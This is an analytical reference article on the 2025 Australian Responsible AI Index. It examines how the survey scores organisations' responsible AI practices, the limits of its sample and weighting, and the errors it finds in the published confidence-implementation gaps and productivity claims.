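# The Australian Responsible AI Index 2025: how it scores organisations and what it found

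## What the Index is and whom it surveys

The Australian Responsible AI Index is a survey that scores organisations in Australia out of 100 on the steps they have taken, or plan to take, to use artificial intelligence responsibly. Typical steps are setting up an AI risk committee, testing AI systems regularly and telling customers when they are dealing with AI. The fourth edition, the research firm Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (the 2025 Index), came out on 26 August 2025. For the 2025 Index, 418 decision makers answered questions about 45 such steps, which Fifth Quadrant calls responsible AI practices. The mean score was 43.

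Fifth Quadrant defines responsible AI as AI "designed and developed with a focus on ethical, safe, transparent, and accountable use", in keeping with fair values for people, society and the environment. The insurer IAG, a sponsor of the first edition, gave the same definition in 2021. That wording is too broad to score an organisation on, so in practice an organisation counts as responsible to the extent that it has done the things on the list. A high score is evidence about its committees, documents, tests and disclosures, but doesn't show whether its AI systems treat people fairly, because nobody examines the systems.

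### Who makes it

Catriona Wallace conceived the Index and developed it with Fifth Quadrant, which runs the survey and shares the intellectual property with her. Ethical AI Advisory, which Wallace then led, and the non-profit Gradient Institute launched the first edition in 2021. IAG and the telecommunications company Telstra sponsored it. Fifth Quadrant (2023) announced the second edition in May 2023. Gradient Institute also supported this edition, and IAG and the toll-road operator Transurban sponsored it.

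The National AI Centre, a government body, sponsored the 2024 and 2025 editions. According to its *About us* page, its job is to help industry "unlock the economic benefits of AI". The Centre dates from 2021 and was part of CSIRO, the national science agency, until it moved to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*.

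That department also wrote the guidance that much of the questionnaire is based on, so the government is paying for a measure of how far organisations follow its own advice. Fifth Quadrant has an interest too. Its blog post about the Index, *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, advertises the firm's work helping organisations with responsible AI. These interests give readers some reason to look at the figures before the commentary, but they don't make the figures wrong.

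### The government texts behind the questions

The older of the two texts, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), sets out eight voluntary principles: fairness; accountability; contestability; human-centred values; reliability and safety; privacy and security; transparency and explainability; and the wellbeing of people, society and the environment. Contestability means that people significantly affected by an AI system can challenge its use or results in good time. The principles describe aims, so a manager could agree with all eight without changing how their organisation uses AI. Fifth Quadrant asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed with one statement about their organisation for each principle, but those answers do not count towards the score.

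The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the department published in September 2024, is much closer to a list of things to do. It has ten parts, known as guardrails. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* they run as follows, here under Fifth Quadrant's short names:

1. Accountability and governance: give AI use an overall owner, a strategy and the training it needs.
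2. Risk management: identify and reduce risks, and keep reassessing them.
3. Data governance and protection: secure AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data.
4. Testing and monitoring: test systems before deployment and watch them afterwards.
5. Human oversight: make sure people can control a system or step in.
6. Transparency: tell end users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content.
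7. Contestability: let affected people challenge how an organisation uses AI and what results.
8. Supply chain transparency: share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Compliance: keep records that let third parties check compliance with the guardrails.
10. Stakeholder engagement: work out the needs of affected people, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

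The guardrails created no new legal duties, but according to the department's *Introduction to the standard*, the first nine closely matched mandatory guardrails that the government was then proposing for high-risk uses of AI. The department aimed this first version mainly at deployers (organisations that use an AI system to provide a product or service) because most Australian businesses using AI are deployers. Fifth Quadrant then added practices to the 2025 questionnaire to reflect the Standard, and sorted all the practices under the ten guardrails.

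That arrangement was out of date within two months. On 21 October 2025 the government published the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), which condensed the ten guardrails into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. It also widened the audience from deployers to include developers. The guidance is now called Essential AI Practices, and a notice from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the old Standard as "no longer in use". The standing of the Ethics Principles is less clear. The department writes that the new guidance "evolves" them as well, and describes their purpose in the past tense. But the National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices* still presents the six practices as aligned with them.

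The change does limited damage to the 2025 Index, because the score counts practices and most of what the guardrails covered is still in the guidance under other headings. For example, channels for challenging AI decisions now fall under the heading on understanding impacts, and supply chain matters are split between accountability and sharing information. The guardrail-by-guardrail presentation of the results is now dated. Fifth Quadrant has since called the Index "aligned with" the new guidance, but for the 2025 edition that can be true only in hindsight, since the survey closed more than five months before the guidance existed.

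### Who answered

Fifth Quadrant ran the survey from 2 April to 5 May 2025 as a 15-minute online questionnaire. It recruited respondents through a specialist business panel, a commercial pool of people in business roles who have signed up to take surveys. Respondents had to be responsible for AI strategy, or have significant influence over it, in an Australian organisation with at least 20 employees. The organisation also had to be using AI or introducing it.

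| Characteristic | Share of the 418 respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Employees in Australia | 20–99: 23%; 100–249: 23%; 250–999: 28%; 1,000 or more: 26% |
| Use of AI | broadly across the business: 42%; in a limited part of it: 42%; still introducing it: 16% |
| Respondent's role | chief information or technology officer: 20%; general manager or director: 18%; head of analytics, AI or data science: 9%; head of innovation: 9%; owner or partner: 8%; chief executive: 5%; head of AI governance, risk or ethics: 5%; other roles: the remainder |
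| Industry | government, health and education: 17%; information media and telecommunications: 15%; production: 15%; financial and other services: 14%; professional services: 12%; retail and hospitality: 11%; transport and logistics: 9%; construction: 7% |

Most respondents run their organisation's technology or the business itself. Only one in twenty has a job title in AI governance, risk or ethics, although the questionnaire covers legal advice, human rights assessments and bias reviews as well as technical testing.

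### What the design can support

A survey like this is reasonably good for comparisons among its respondents. It can show which practices they report more often than others, whether respondents from large organisations report more practices than those from smaller ones, and how respondents' confidence compares with the practices they tick. It is much weaker evidence about Australian business in general, though people regularly use it that way. For example, when the 2024 edition came out, the industry minister, Ed Husic, reported in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* that 78 per cent of "Australian businesses" believed they were implementing AI safely and responsibly.

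The smallest organisations in the 2025 survey had 20 staff, so it leaves out nearly all Australian businesses by number. In June 2025, 97.3% of businesses had fewer than 20 employees, according to Bureau of Statistics counts in the Australian Small Business and Family Enterprise Ombudsman's *Small Business Counts* (2025). That figure makes the omission look worse than it is, because 64% of all businesses have no employees. Businesses with fewer than 20 staff account for 39.0% of national employment, according to the Queensland Government Statistician's Office, so most people work in businesses above the size cut-off. The survey provides no direct evidence about a café or a five-person accounting firm, yet the government's business website recommends the Index to "smaller organisations". It says in *Discover your responsible AI maturity* that the Index shows small steps can lead to greater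 productivity, but a one-off survey cannot show that the steps caused the productivity.

The restriction to AI users also excludes a large group of businesses. Fifth Quadrant runs a separate monthly survey of small and medium enterprises for the National AI Centre, which includes businesses that do not use AI. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of those surveyed had adopted AI to some degree between December 2025 and February 2026. (The match with the Index's mean of 43 is a coincidence.) Many of the other 57% would not have qualified for the Index. Leaving them out is sensible because a business without AI has little to govern, but the Index's mean therefore describes only AI adopters.

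Fifth Quadrant weights the monthly survey's answers by industry, state and number of employees so that the results reflect the national mix of businesses. The 2025 Index report mentions no weighting, and its sample leans heavily towards large organisations. By this reference's calculation from the June 2025 counts, 7% of businesses with 20 or more employees (5,322 of 73,179) have at least 200, whereas 54% of the Index sample have at least 250.

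The mix of organisation sizes affects the overall mean because scores rise with size: the mean is 40 for organisations with 20–99 employees, 41 for 100–249, 45 for 250–999 and 47 for 1,000 or more. This reference's own rough reweighting gives businesses with 20–199 staff 93% of the weight, at a score of 40 or 41, and larger ones 7%, at a score between 41 and 47. This lowers the overall mean from 43 to 40 or 41. The reweighting probably overcorrects if larger businesses are more likely to use AI. The official counts are also an imperfect benchmark, because the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Counts of Australian Businesses, including Entries and Exits* (2026) excludes general government while the Index includes it. A shift of two or three points would not change the general picture, but it is larger than the one-point fall from 2024 that Fifth Quadrant reports.

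Weighting would not fix the problem of recruiting respondents through a panel. In a random sample of 418, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way (this reference's calculation: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 418) = 0.048). That formula assumes every eligible organisation had a known chance of selection, but nobody knows those chances for a panel. People who join business survey panels and are responsible for AI may differ from other managers in ways no one has measured.

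Fifth Quadrant argues that the result generalises because nearly 250 organisations later completed the self-assessment tool, an online version of the questionnaire, and averaged 44, close to the Index's 43. The firm takes this to suggest "a fair reading of the national picture". This is weak support, because the organisations chose to use the tool and so are no more random a sample than the panel. Their scores are also more spread out, with 31% of organisations in the lowest score band and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the 2025 Index.

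Finally, one person answers for each organisation, and the report describes no check on the answers, which could overstate or understate what the organisation does. A technology chief who designed the AI strategy has reasons to describe it generously, and a head of marketing may not know that the legal team sought advice on liability.

The most widely reported practice in the 2025 Index is keeping comprehensive documentation of the AI development process, including model architecture and training procedures. 49% of respondents said their organisation does this. Yet only 34% said their organisation develops AI systems internally, and fewer than one in five said it contracts a software company to build bespoke ones. The most common approach, reported by 67%, is to use systems from outside vendors. The 49% figure could be accurate only if nearly every organisation that builds or commissions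 its own AI keeps full development records, or if a good many buyers hold such records for products they did not build. It seems likelier that some respondents read the question loosely and counted a vendor's manual or their own notes on setting up the software.

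## How answers become a score out of 100

Loose answers matter because every tick earns points. An organisation can have a practice in place, plan to introduce it, or do neither, and Fifth Quadrant awards 2, 1 or 0 points accordingly. The firm sorts the 45 practices into five groups, which it calls dimensions, and rescales each dimension to 20 points so that the five add up to 100:

dimension score = 20 × (2 × practices in place + practices planned) ÷ (2 × practices in the dimension)

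For example, the explainability and contestability dimension has six practices, which cover explaining how AI systems reach decisions and letting people challenge those decisions. An organisation with three of the six in place and one more planned gets 7 of the 12 available points, which converts to 11.7 out of 20 (20 × 7 ÷ 12).

Each of the five dimensions is worth 20 points, but the longest has more than twice as many practices as the shortest, so a practice in a shorter dimension is worth more. The point values below are this report's own calculations. They divide 20 by the number of practices in the dimension and give half of the result for a practice that is only planned. The mean scores come from Fifth Quadrant.

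| Dimension | Practices | Points for one in place | Points for one planned | Mean score in 2025, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability and oversight | 13 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 7 |
| Safety and resilience | 11 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 8 |
| Fairness | 7 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 9 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 9 |
| Explainability and contestability | 6 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 10 |

### What the weighting does

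The 2025 report lists practices by guardrail and doesn't show which dimension each one belongs to. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024) shows this for the 38 older practices. Version control for code and data counts towards explainability, so it earns 3.3 points. Giving clearly designated people responsibility for responsible AI counts towards accountability and earns 1.5. Hiring a more diverse workforce counts towards fairness and earns 2.9. These differences seem to come only from the number of questions in each dimension.

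The effect on a single organisation's score can be large. An organisation that has completed all 24 accountability and safety practices, and has done and planned nothing else, scores 40, while one that has completed only the 21 practices in the other three dimensions scores 60.

Giving every practice the same value would have a drawback too, because dimensions with more practices would then carry more weight, as the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out. Accountability would count for 29 of the 100 points and explainability for 13. Fifth Quadrant's choice is defensible, and it barely affects the national mean. By this reference's estimate, equal weights for all practices would lower the part of the score that comes from practices in place by less than one point.

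Adding the dimensions together also lets a high score in one offset a low score in another. An organisation that has every practice in place except those for fairness, and has no plans for those, scores 80 and counts as Leading. The OECD handbook describes this offsetting and suggests other methods for an index that combines very different but equally important goals. Groups with similar average totals can also have different weaknesses. Users of the self-assessment tool had almost the same average as the Index sample, but Fifth Quadrant reports that their weakest dimension was fairness, at 7, with the other four at 9 or 10. In the 2025 Index, the weakest was accountability, and fairness scored 9.

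Some practices overlap, so one action can earn points twice. Informing stakeholders, including customers, about the use of AI is one transparency practice, and informing end users when an AI system is in use is another. A single website notice could justify ticking both, for 5 points. Setting up an AI risk committee, designating responsible roles and requiring training for AI developers and deployers together earn only 4.6.

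The published rule also has no "not applicable" category. A 30-person firm that only uses a vendor's chatbot gets no points for version control of code and data unless it has or plans such a system, even if it has no code to control.

### Points for plans

An organisation that plans to adopt all 45 practices but has adopted none gets half marks in every dimension, so it scores 50. That puts it in the Implementing segment, which Fifth Quadrant describes as "actively implementing responsible AI with solid frameworks". An organisation that has 22 practices in place, spread evenly across the dimensions, and plans no others scores about 49, which puts it one segment lower, in Developing.

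Plans arguably deserve some credit, since an organisation that intends to test its AI systems is probably closer to doing so than one that has never considered it. But plans are easy to report, and the rule published in 2025 refers only to "the future", whereas the 2024 edition specified plans for the next 12 months.

The 2025 report doesn't give the share of organisations planning each practice, but the published adoption rates can be used to estimate how much of the mean score of 43 comes from plans. The rates for the 45 practices average 32%, or about 14 practices per organisation. These would produce 32 points if all practices had equal value, and produce about 33 when their different values are included. The second figure assumes that the seven practices new in 2025 belong to the dimensions their wording suggests, which reproduces the published number of practices in each dimension.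 The remaining ten points or so, nearly a quarter of the mean score, must come from plans, equivalent to about nine planned practices per organisation.

The 2024 report gives both implemented and planned rates for every practice, so we can use it to check the method. Putting those rates into the formula gives 43.6, compared with the published mean of 44. Implemented practices contribute 32.8 of the 43.6 points and planned practices contribute 10.8, so the 2025 estimate looks about right.

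Plans matter most in the middle of the scale. The last two columns of the next table are this reference's estimates. Dividing the average number of practices in place (the midpoint of Fifth Quadrant's range) by 45 gives the points from practices, and the rest of the mean score is treated as points from plans. The estimates could be out by a point or two because they ignore differences in value between practices.

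| Segment | Score band | Share of organisations | Mean score | Average practices in place | Points from practices in place | Points from plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | 0–24 | 17% | 16 | 4–5 | 10 | 6 |
| Developing | 25–49 | 48% | 37 | 11–12 | 26 | 11 |
| Implementing | 50–69 | 23% | 57 | 18–19 | 41 | 16 |
| Leading | 70–100 | 12% | 81 | 32–33 | 72 | 9 |

The average organisation in the Implementing segment has fewer than half of the practices in place. Without points for its plans, it would score about 41 and fall in the Developing segment. The name "Implementing" therefore overstates how much these organisations have typically done, and the 35% of organisations in the top two segments is not the share that has most of the practices in place.

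### Which organisations score higher

The seven-point gap between organisations with 1,000 or more employees (47) and those with 20–99 (40) comes mainly from the number of practices in place. The largest organisations average 16 practices and the smaller ones 13, and three extra practices add about 6.7 points. Scores still vary widely within each group, with 9% of the smaller organisations in the Leading segment and 16% of the largest in Emerging.

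Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) attributes the gap to larger organisations' greater resources, infrastructure and strategic alignment. The full report suggests that some of the practices may also be more relevant to large organisations, and both explanations could be true. A company with 5,000 staff has more use for a formal AI risk committee than one with 25, where the owner may make every decision about AI.

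The gap by experience is larger. Among the 351 organisations already using AI, those with four or more years of use average 54 and the rest average 42. The full report's statement that "Experience drives responsible AI maturity" is too strong, because experience and size overlap and the report doesn't separate their effects. Of the AI users with 1,000 or more staff, 35% have at least four years' experience, compared with 12% of those with 20–99. If the whole 12-point gap were due to experience, the large organisations' greater experience would account for nearly three of the seven points between them and the small ones (0.23 × 12 = 2.8).

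The 12-point gap is also new. In the report, the experienced group's mean is 11 points above its 2024 level. That implies a 2024 mean of 43, which is lower than the 46 averaged by organisations in their first year of AI use in the 2024 edition. If governance steadily improved with years of practice, the same pattern should have appeared in 2024. The experienced group in 2025 contains only 75 organisations, so a different mix of respondents may explain much of the change.

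### Whether safeguards match risk

Fifth Quadrant also gives each AI user a risk score from 0 to 10, with one point for each of ten uses of AI that it considers high risk:

- four types of technology: computer vision, AI agents (systems that can act autonomously), robotics and predictive analytics
- three areas of internal use: recruitment, legal and compliance work, and employee performance and development
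- three uses with customers: changing prices on the basis of past interactions, recommending products on the same basis, and using earlier information to personalise a service.

The firm then compared the Index scores of four risk groups and their rates of adopting five safeguards.

| | Very low risk (0–1) | Low risk (2–3) | Moderate risk (4–5) | High risk (6–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
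| Organisations | 88 | 94 | 82 | 87 |
| Mean Index score | 34 | 40 | 46 | 58 |
| Reviewed data and algorithms for bias | 30% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Assessed impacts on stakeholders | 19% | 29% | 33% | 51% |
| Informed stakeholders about AI use | 39% | 34% | 43% | 52% |
| Tested and validated regularly | 25% | 37% | 33% | 49% |
| Applied AI-specific cybersecurity frameworks | 20% | 22% | 35% | 41% |

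The Fifth Quadrant summary interprets this as organisations "appropriately matching" higher-risk uses with stronger capabilities, in a way that enables "safe deployment". The figures do rule out the possibility that the organisations with the most high-risk uses have the weakest governance, because all five safeguards are more common in the high-risk group than in the very low-risk group.

"Appropriately" is harder to justify. Only 49% of the high-risk group test their systems regularly, and only 41% apply cybersecurity frameworks designed for AI. If these uses really are high risk, then about half of the organisations most involved in them lack a basic safeguard. The full report's claim of "nearly double" the adoption rates "across all key safeguards" is also wrong for one of the five, since informing stakeholders rises only from 39% to 52%, a factor of 1.3. (The dip in testing from 37%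 to 33% is small enough to be chance in groups of this size.)

A more basic problem is that the risk score counts how many of ten listed uses an organisation has, and gives each use the same weight. An employer that uses AI only to screen thousands of job applicants gets 1 point and counts as very low risk. A retailer that uses AI for product recommendations, personalised offers, price adjustments, sales forecasts, a shopping agent and cameras that count stock gets 6 points and counts as high risk. The score therefore partly measures how widely an organisation uses AI. The high-risk group typically uses five AI applications and the very low-risk group two. Organisations that use more AI have more reason to set up governance for it, and often more staff to do the work, whether or not any particular use is dangerous.

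Fifth Quadrant asks about safeguards across the whole organisation, so its survey can't show whether they apply to the risky systems. A bank could test its customer chatbot every week, never test its recruitment software, and still report regular testing. To find out whether safeguards match risk, Fifth Quadrant would need to ask about individual systems. Some of the correlation may also arise because respondents who tend to say yes will report more uses of AI and more safeguards.

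### The claim about productivity

The day after the report came out, Fifth Quadrant (2025) wrote in a blog post of "measurable benefits from responsible AI adoption". A day later, its press release *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025) listed as its first key finding that "30% of organisations report productivity gains from responsible AI".

The 30% figure comes from the survey question "To what extent has AI achieved the following outcomes for your organisation?", which doesn't mention responsible AI. The 30% are those who rated "resource optimisation and productivity" at 9 or 10 out of 10, which Fifth Quadrant labels "fully achieved". They could include organisations with no responsible AI practices. The executive summary correctly describes the result as something AI delivers, but the full report puts it in a chapter on the business outcomes of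 responsible AI, which may be where the confusion began.

A better argument for the claim compares segments, because organisations with more practices do tend to report more benefits from AI.

| Outcome rated "fully achieved" | Emerging | Developing | Implementing | Leading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity and use of resources | 25% | 25% | 35% | 47% |
| Customer experience | 16% | 22% | 31% | 60% |
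| Employee experience | 14% | 19% | 31% | 56% |
| Faster access to accurate data | 29% | 27% | 25% | 44% |
| Quality control | 29% | 19% | 31% | 44% |
| Revenue, profit or cash flow | 25% | 16% | 27% | 33% |

(The executive summary attaches the 47% for Leading organisations to customer experience by mistake. A trade press article, HCAMag's *Rise in firms 'leading' in AI adoption, says new report*, has the figures the right way round.)

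The Leading segment stands out on every row, but results in the segments below it don't improve consistently with maturity. Developing organisations have about seven more practices in place than Emerging ones, yet they report the same rate of productivity gains and do worse on revenue and quality control. This counts against the government's claim about small steps in *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, because the move from Emerging to Developing is about the closest thing to a small step in this survey. With only 70 organisations in Emerging and 50 in Leading, none of these percentages is precise. Even if both groups were random samples, the 22-point difference in productivity gains between Emerging and Leading would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way (this reference's calculation).

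Even if the difference is real, the two segments also differ in ways other than responsible AI that could affect productivity. In the Leading segment, 46% of organisations have 1,000 or more staff, compared with 24% in Emerging, and 66% use AI broadly across the business, compared with 31%. Among Emerging organisations, 27% are still introducing AI, which means many have had little time to benefit from it. It is also possible that managers who see benefits from AI then spend more on governing it, so that the benefits lead to the responsible practices. Finally, the same person in each organisation rated the benefits and reported the practices in the same 15 minutes, and someone who is proud of the AI programme may be generous about both.

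Fifth Quadrant did ask some questions that are closer to the claim. When asked to weigh the costs and benefits of building a responsible AI system, 54% of respondents said the benefits were greater. The share was 78% in Leading organisations and 29% in Emerging ones. Among organisations that have AI standards or guidelines, 84% of Leading respondents said these had brought greater operational efficiency and lower risk, compared with 26% of Emerging respondents. This second result is probably the source of the press release's "up to 3x greater operational and innovation gains". The question was about responsible AI, but its wording, "What value has your organisation gained", assumes that there was some. The answers are managers' opinions about what caused an improvement, not measurements of output. Those opinions may also explain the scores, since managers who expect responsible AI to bring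 benefits have more reason to adopt the practices.

A study would provide better evidence if it followed the same organisations over time and compared the output of those that adopted responsible AI practices with that of similar ones that had not yet done so. Research on responsible AI in companies has rarely used designs that can isolate cause. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies involving industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106, and only two ran controlled experiments.

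## Confidence compared with practices in place

Fifth Quadrant also asked respondents to rate how well their organisation performs in nine of the ten guardrail areas, and these ratings are much more favourable than the adoption figures. The firm calls the difference the confidence–implementation gap and, in its executive summary, describes it as the "most significant discovery" of the 2025 Index.

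### What organisations say they have done

None of the 45 practices is in place at more than half of the organisations.

| Most common practices | Share | Least common practices | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documenting the AI development process | 49% | Checking vendors' claims about performance | 21% |
| Producing materials that explain AI inputs and decisions | 42% | Oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous systems | 23% |
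| Reviewing training data and algorithms for bias | 41% | Requiring training for AI developers and deployers | 24% |
| Informing stakeholders about AI use | 41% | Assessing risks and opportunities for human rights | 25% |
| Telling end users how the organisation uses their personal data | 40% | Giving designated people responsibility for responsible AI | 25% |

Adoption rates for the listed practices fall between 25% and 42%, except for documentation and the three rarest practices. Fifth Quadrant concludes that many organisations are able to explain their AI systems but don't have the governance needed to keep those systems responsible. The figures support this only weakly, since adoption averages 35% for the four practices under contestability, which include explaining decisions, and 31% for the eight under accountability and governance (this reference's calculation).

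The low figure for checking vendors' claims is more worrying, because 67% of organisations use outside vendors' AI systems but only 21% report this check. At least 46% must therefore be using such systems without reporting it. The item's wording may explain part of this, since it refers to organisations "planning to use" third-party or black-box models, and some that already use them may have skipped it. But even in the Leading segment only 50% report the check, making it that segment's least common practice.

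### How Fifth Quadrant calculates the gap

The calculation for human oversight, the area with the largest gap, has three steps:

1. Respondents rated their organisation from 0 to 10 on whether it has effective ways for people to control AI systems or intervene when something goes wrong. 58% gave a rating of 8, 9 or 10, which Fifth Quadrant labels high confidence.
2. Fifth Quadrant chose one practice to compare with that rating: specific oversight and control measures that reflect the self-learning or autonomous nature of an AI system. 23% have it in place.
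3. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives a gap of 35 points.

The next table covers the nine guardrails in the comparison, which leaves out supply chain transparency because Fifth Quadrant did not ask for a confidence rating on it. Four guardrails have two pairs of figures, and their published gap appears to be the average of the two differences. The last two columns are this reference's calculations. "Recalculated gap" repeats the subtraction using the published percentages, and "gap using all practices" replaces the figures for the chosen practices with the average for all the practices Fifth Quadrant lists under the guardrail.

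| Guardrail | Rated 8–10 | Chosen practice and share with it in place | Published gap | Recalculated gap | Gap using all practices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human oversight | 58% | oversight and control measures: 23% | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Testing and monitoring | 54%; 56% | regular testing: 34%; ongoing auditing: 31% | 33 | 22.5 | 22 |
| Accountability and governance | 51%; 50% | designated roles: 25%; required training: 24% | 27 | 26 | 19 |
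| Contestability | 57% | recourse mechanisms: 30% | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| Data governance and protection | 59% | tracing the origin of data: 30% | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Stakeholder engagement | 48%; 54% | engaging diverse external stakeholders: 34%; required training: 24% | 23 | 22 | 20 |
| Risk management | 51% | impact assessments: 30% | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Transparency | 54% | informing stakeholders: 41% | 13 | 13 | 19 |
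| Compliance | 52%; 52% | development documentation: 49%; best practice guidelines: 36% | 10 | 9.5 | 13 |

Two of the published gaps are wrong. The gap for testing and monitoring is published as 33 points, but the two differences are 20 and 25, so it should be about 23. The 33 may be a typing error. The gap for data governance is published as 25 points, but 59 minus 30 is 29. The gaps for accountability and stakeholder engagement are each off by one point, which could be due to rounding, and the other five are correct.

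The full report says the gaps are largest in human oversight and in testing and monitoring. Correcting the errors moves testing and monitoring from second place to fifth, and data governance up to second. The executive summary prints the 33-point figure beside the four percentages that contradict it, and omits data governance from its list of the most pronounced gaps. The average gap across the nine guardrails falls only from 24 points to 23.

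### The choice of practice

The human oversight gap depends heavily on which practice is compared with the confidence statement. Fifth Quadrant used a narrow one, having measures for self-learning or autonomous systems. A company whose only AI is a vendor's writing assistant might have no such measures, but have an employee check every draft and reasonably rate its oversight at 8. The questionnaire includes a closer match, having mechanisms that let people intervene in critical AI decisions. Since 37% of organisations have these, using that practice reduces the gap to 21 points.

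Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* goes further and treats the 23% as the share of organisations that have "fully implemented" human oversight. It is the share with one of two oversight practices. The published figures don't show how many organisations have at least one of the two, but the answer must lie between 37% and 60%. (The upper figure assumes that no organisation has both, which is very unlikely.)

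Contestability has a similar problem, because the confidence statement covers both explaining decisions and letting people contest them. Fifth Quadrant compared confidence with the share of organisations that have recourse mechanisms for members of the public harmed by an AI system, and found a gap of 27 points. The gap would be 21 points using formal processes for challenging AI decisions, which 36% of organisations have, and 15 points using explanatory materials.

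Comparing confidence with a more closely matched practice can also widen the gap. Fifth Quadrant compared confidence in keeping structured records for compliance (52%) with documentation of AI development (49%), a gap of three percentage points. But the questionnaire also covers structured records of AI system use, which 32% keep. Using that figure instead widens the gap to 20 points.

To see how much the choice of rating and practice matters, this reference subtracted the figure for every practice from every confidence rating under the same guardrail. All 66 gaps are positive, ranging from 3 to 35 points, and the headline gap of 35 for human oversight is the largest. The averages in the last column of the table run from 13 to 28, with an overall mean of 21, so "about 20 points" is a fairer summary than 35. Human oversight still has the largest average gap, followed by data governance.

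The size of the gap also depends partly on where Fifth Quadrant set the cutoff for high confidence. An 8 counts as high confidence in this question, but when Fifth Quadrant asked about the capability to design and build responsible AI, it labelled an 8 "moderately capable" and reserved "highly capable" for 9 and 10. Only 24% gave their organisation a 9 or 10 for capability, which is lower than the 32% average adoption rate across the 45 practices. Because the capability question is different, this doesn't show that the gap would vanish with a cutoff of 9. Also, no rating on a ten-point scale is equivalent to having a particular practice.

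### Which organisations are confident

Subtracting one percentage from another also doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. The same people answered both questions, so the 35-point gap for human oversight is the smallest possible share of the sample that is confident without the chosen practice. The share is 35% if every organisation with the practice is confident, and it could be as high as 58%. So at least 60% of the confident organisations lack that practice (35 ÷ 58), and at least 36% lack mechanisms for human intervention (21 ÷ 58).

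The subtraction can't show whether confident organisations are more likely than unconfident ones to lack the practice. The results by maturity segment suggest they are less likely to, since confidence rises with the Index score. The last two columns of the next table are this reference's calculations from Fifth Quadrant's figures.

| Segment | Rated 8–10 on human oversight | Average share rating 8–10 across all 13 statements | Average share of the 45 practices in place |
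| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging | 40% | 38% | 10% |
| Developing | 54% | 50% | 26% |
| Implementing | 69% | 63% | 41% |
| Leading | 80% | 72% | 72% |

Confidence rises much more slowly than the number of practices in place. The average Leading organisation has about seven times as many practices as the average Emerging one, but high confidence ratings are only about twice as common among Leading organisations. In the Emerging segment, 40% are highly confident about human oversight and only 17% have mechanisms for human intervention, so at least 23% are highly confident without having them. Fifth Quadrant also noticed "misplaced optimism" in the less mature segments in 2024, when it asked about the capability to build responsible AI.

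The method of comparison produces some of this pattern. The segments are based on reported practices, so a respondent who overlooks several practices is placed in a lower segment, even though their confidence is the same. That alone would make the lower segments look overconfident, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a difference as large as 38% against 10%.

Some respondents were confident about their human oversight but still wanted to improve it. About 66% said that developing more effective oversight was a high or very high priority for the next 12 months, and 58% were confident about their oversight, so at least 24% must have been in both groups (58 + 66 − 100).

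### Why 58, 49 and 35 points are not a trend

Earlier editions reported larger gaps. Fifth Quadrant's *The Responsible AI Index* (2022), a summary of the second edition, gives an average gap of 58 points, and the 2024 edition gives 49. The 2025 gap for human oversight is 35 points. Together, these figures could suggest that Australian organisations are becoming more realistic, or are catching up with their claims.

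But the two earlier figures measure something else. For each, Fifth Quadrant took the average agreement with the eight statements based on Australia's AI Ethics Principles, such as "Our AI systems are designed to be safe", and subtracted the average adoption rate of eight selected practices. The gap was 58 points in 2022 (82% minus 24%) and 49 points in 2024 (78% minus 29%). Agreeing with a general statement is easier than rating performance at 8 or more, so the older method should produce larger gaps even if nothing has changed. The 35 is also the largest of nine gaps, whereas 58 and 49 are averages. The corresponding average for 2025 is 23.

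The selected practices also changed between 2022 and 2024. For transparency, Fifth Quadrant used explanatory materials in 2022 and public reporting on the limits of AI systems in 2024. In 2024, 39% of organisations had explanatory materials and 29% reported publicly, so keeping the 2022 practice would have reduced that year's transparency gap from 47 points to 37.

The 2022 figures also have problems. The summary gives average agreement as 84%, but its eight figures average 82%. Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2022* (2022), the full report on the same survey, lists slightly lower agreement for most of the principles. Its figures average 79%, which would make the gap 55 percentage points. CSIRO (2023) used the 82% but said that less than 24% of businesses had "actual measures in place". That can't be right, because 24% is the average across eight practices, and 26% of businesses had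 the most common one in place.

Agreement with the eight principles remained high in 2025, at 76% to 84%, with an average of 80%. The eight practices that Fifth Quadrant selected in 2024 had an average adoption rate of 29% in 2025 (30, 25, 34, 28, 33, 25, 30 and 25). By the 2024 method, the gap between agreement and adoption was therefore 51 points in 2025, compared with 48 or 49 the year before. The increase is too small to mean much, but there is no sign of the gap closing.

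### Why the gap is probably real

In 2025, 80% of respondents agreed that their organisation has "a timely process in place" for people to challenge the use or outcomes of its AI systems, but only 36% reported having developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. This is the best evidence of a gap between confidence and practice, although Fifth Quadrant doesn't make the comparison. Both questions are about whether a process exists, so the comparison doesn't depend on what counts as a high rating. At least 44% of respondents agreed that they had a process but did not report a formal one. In the Emerging segment, the figure is at least 52%, because 69% agreed and at most 17% can have reported a formal one.

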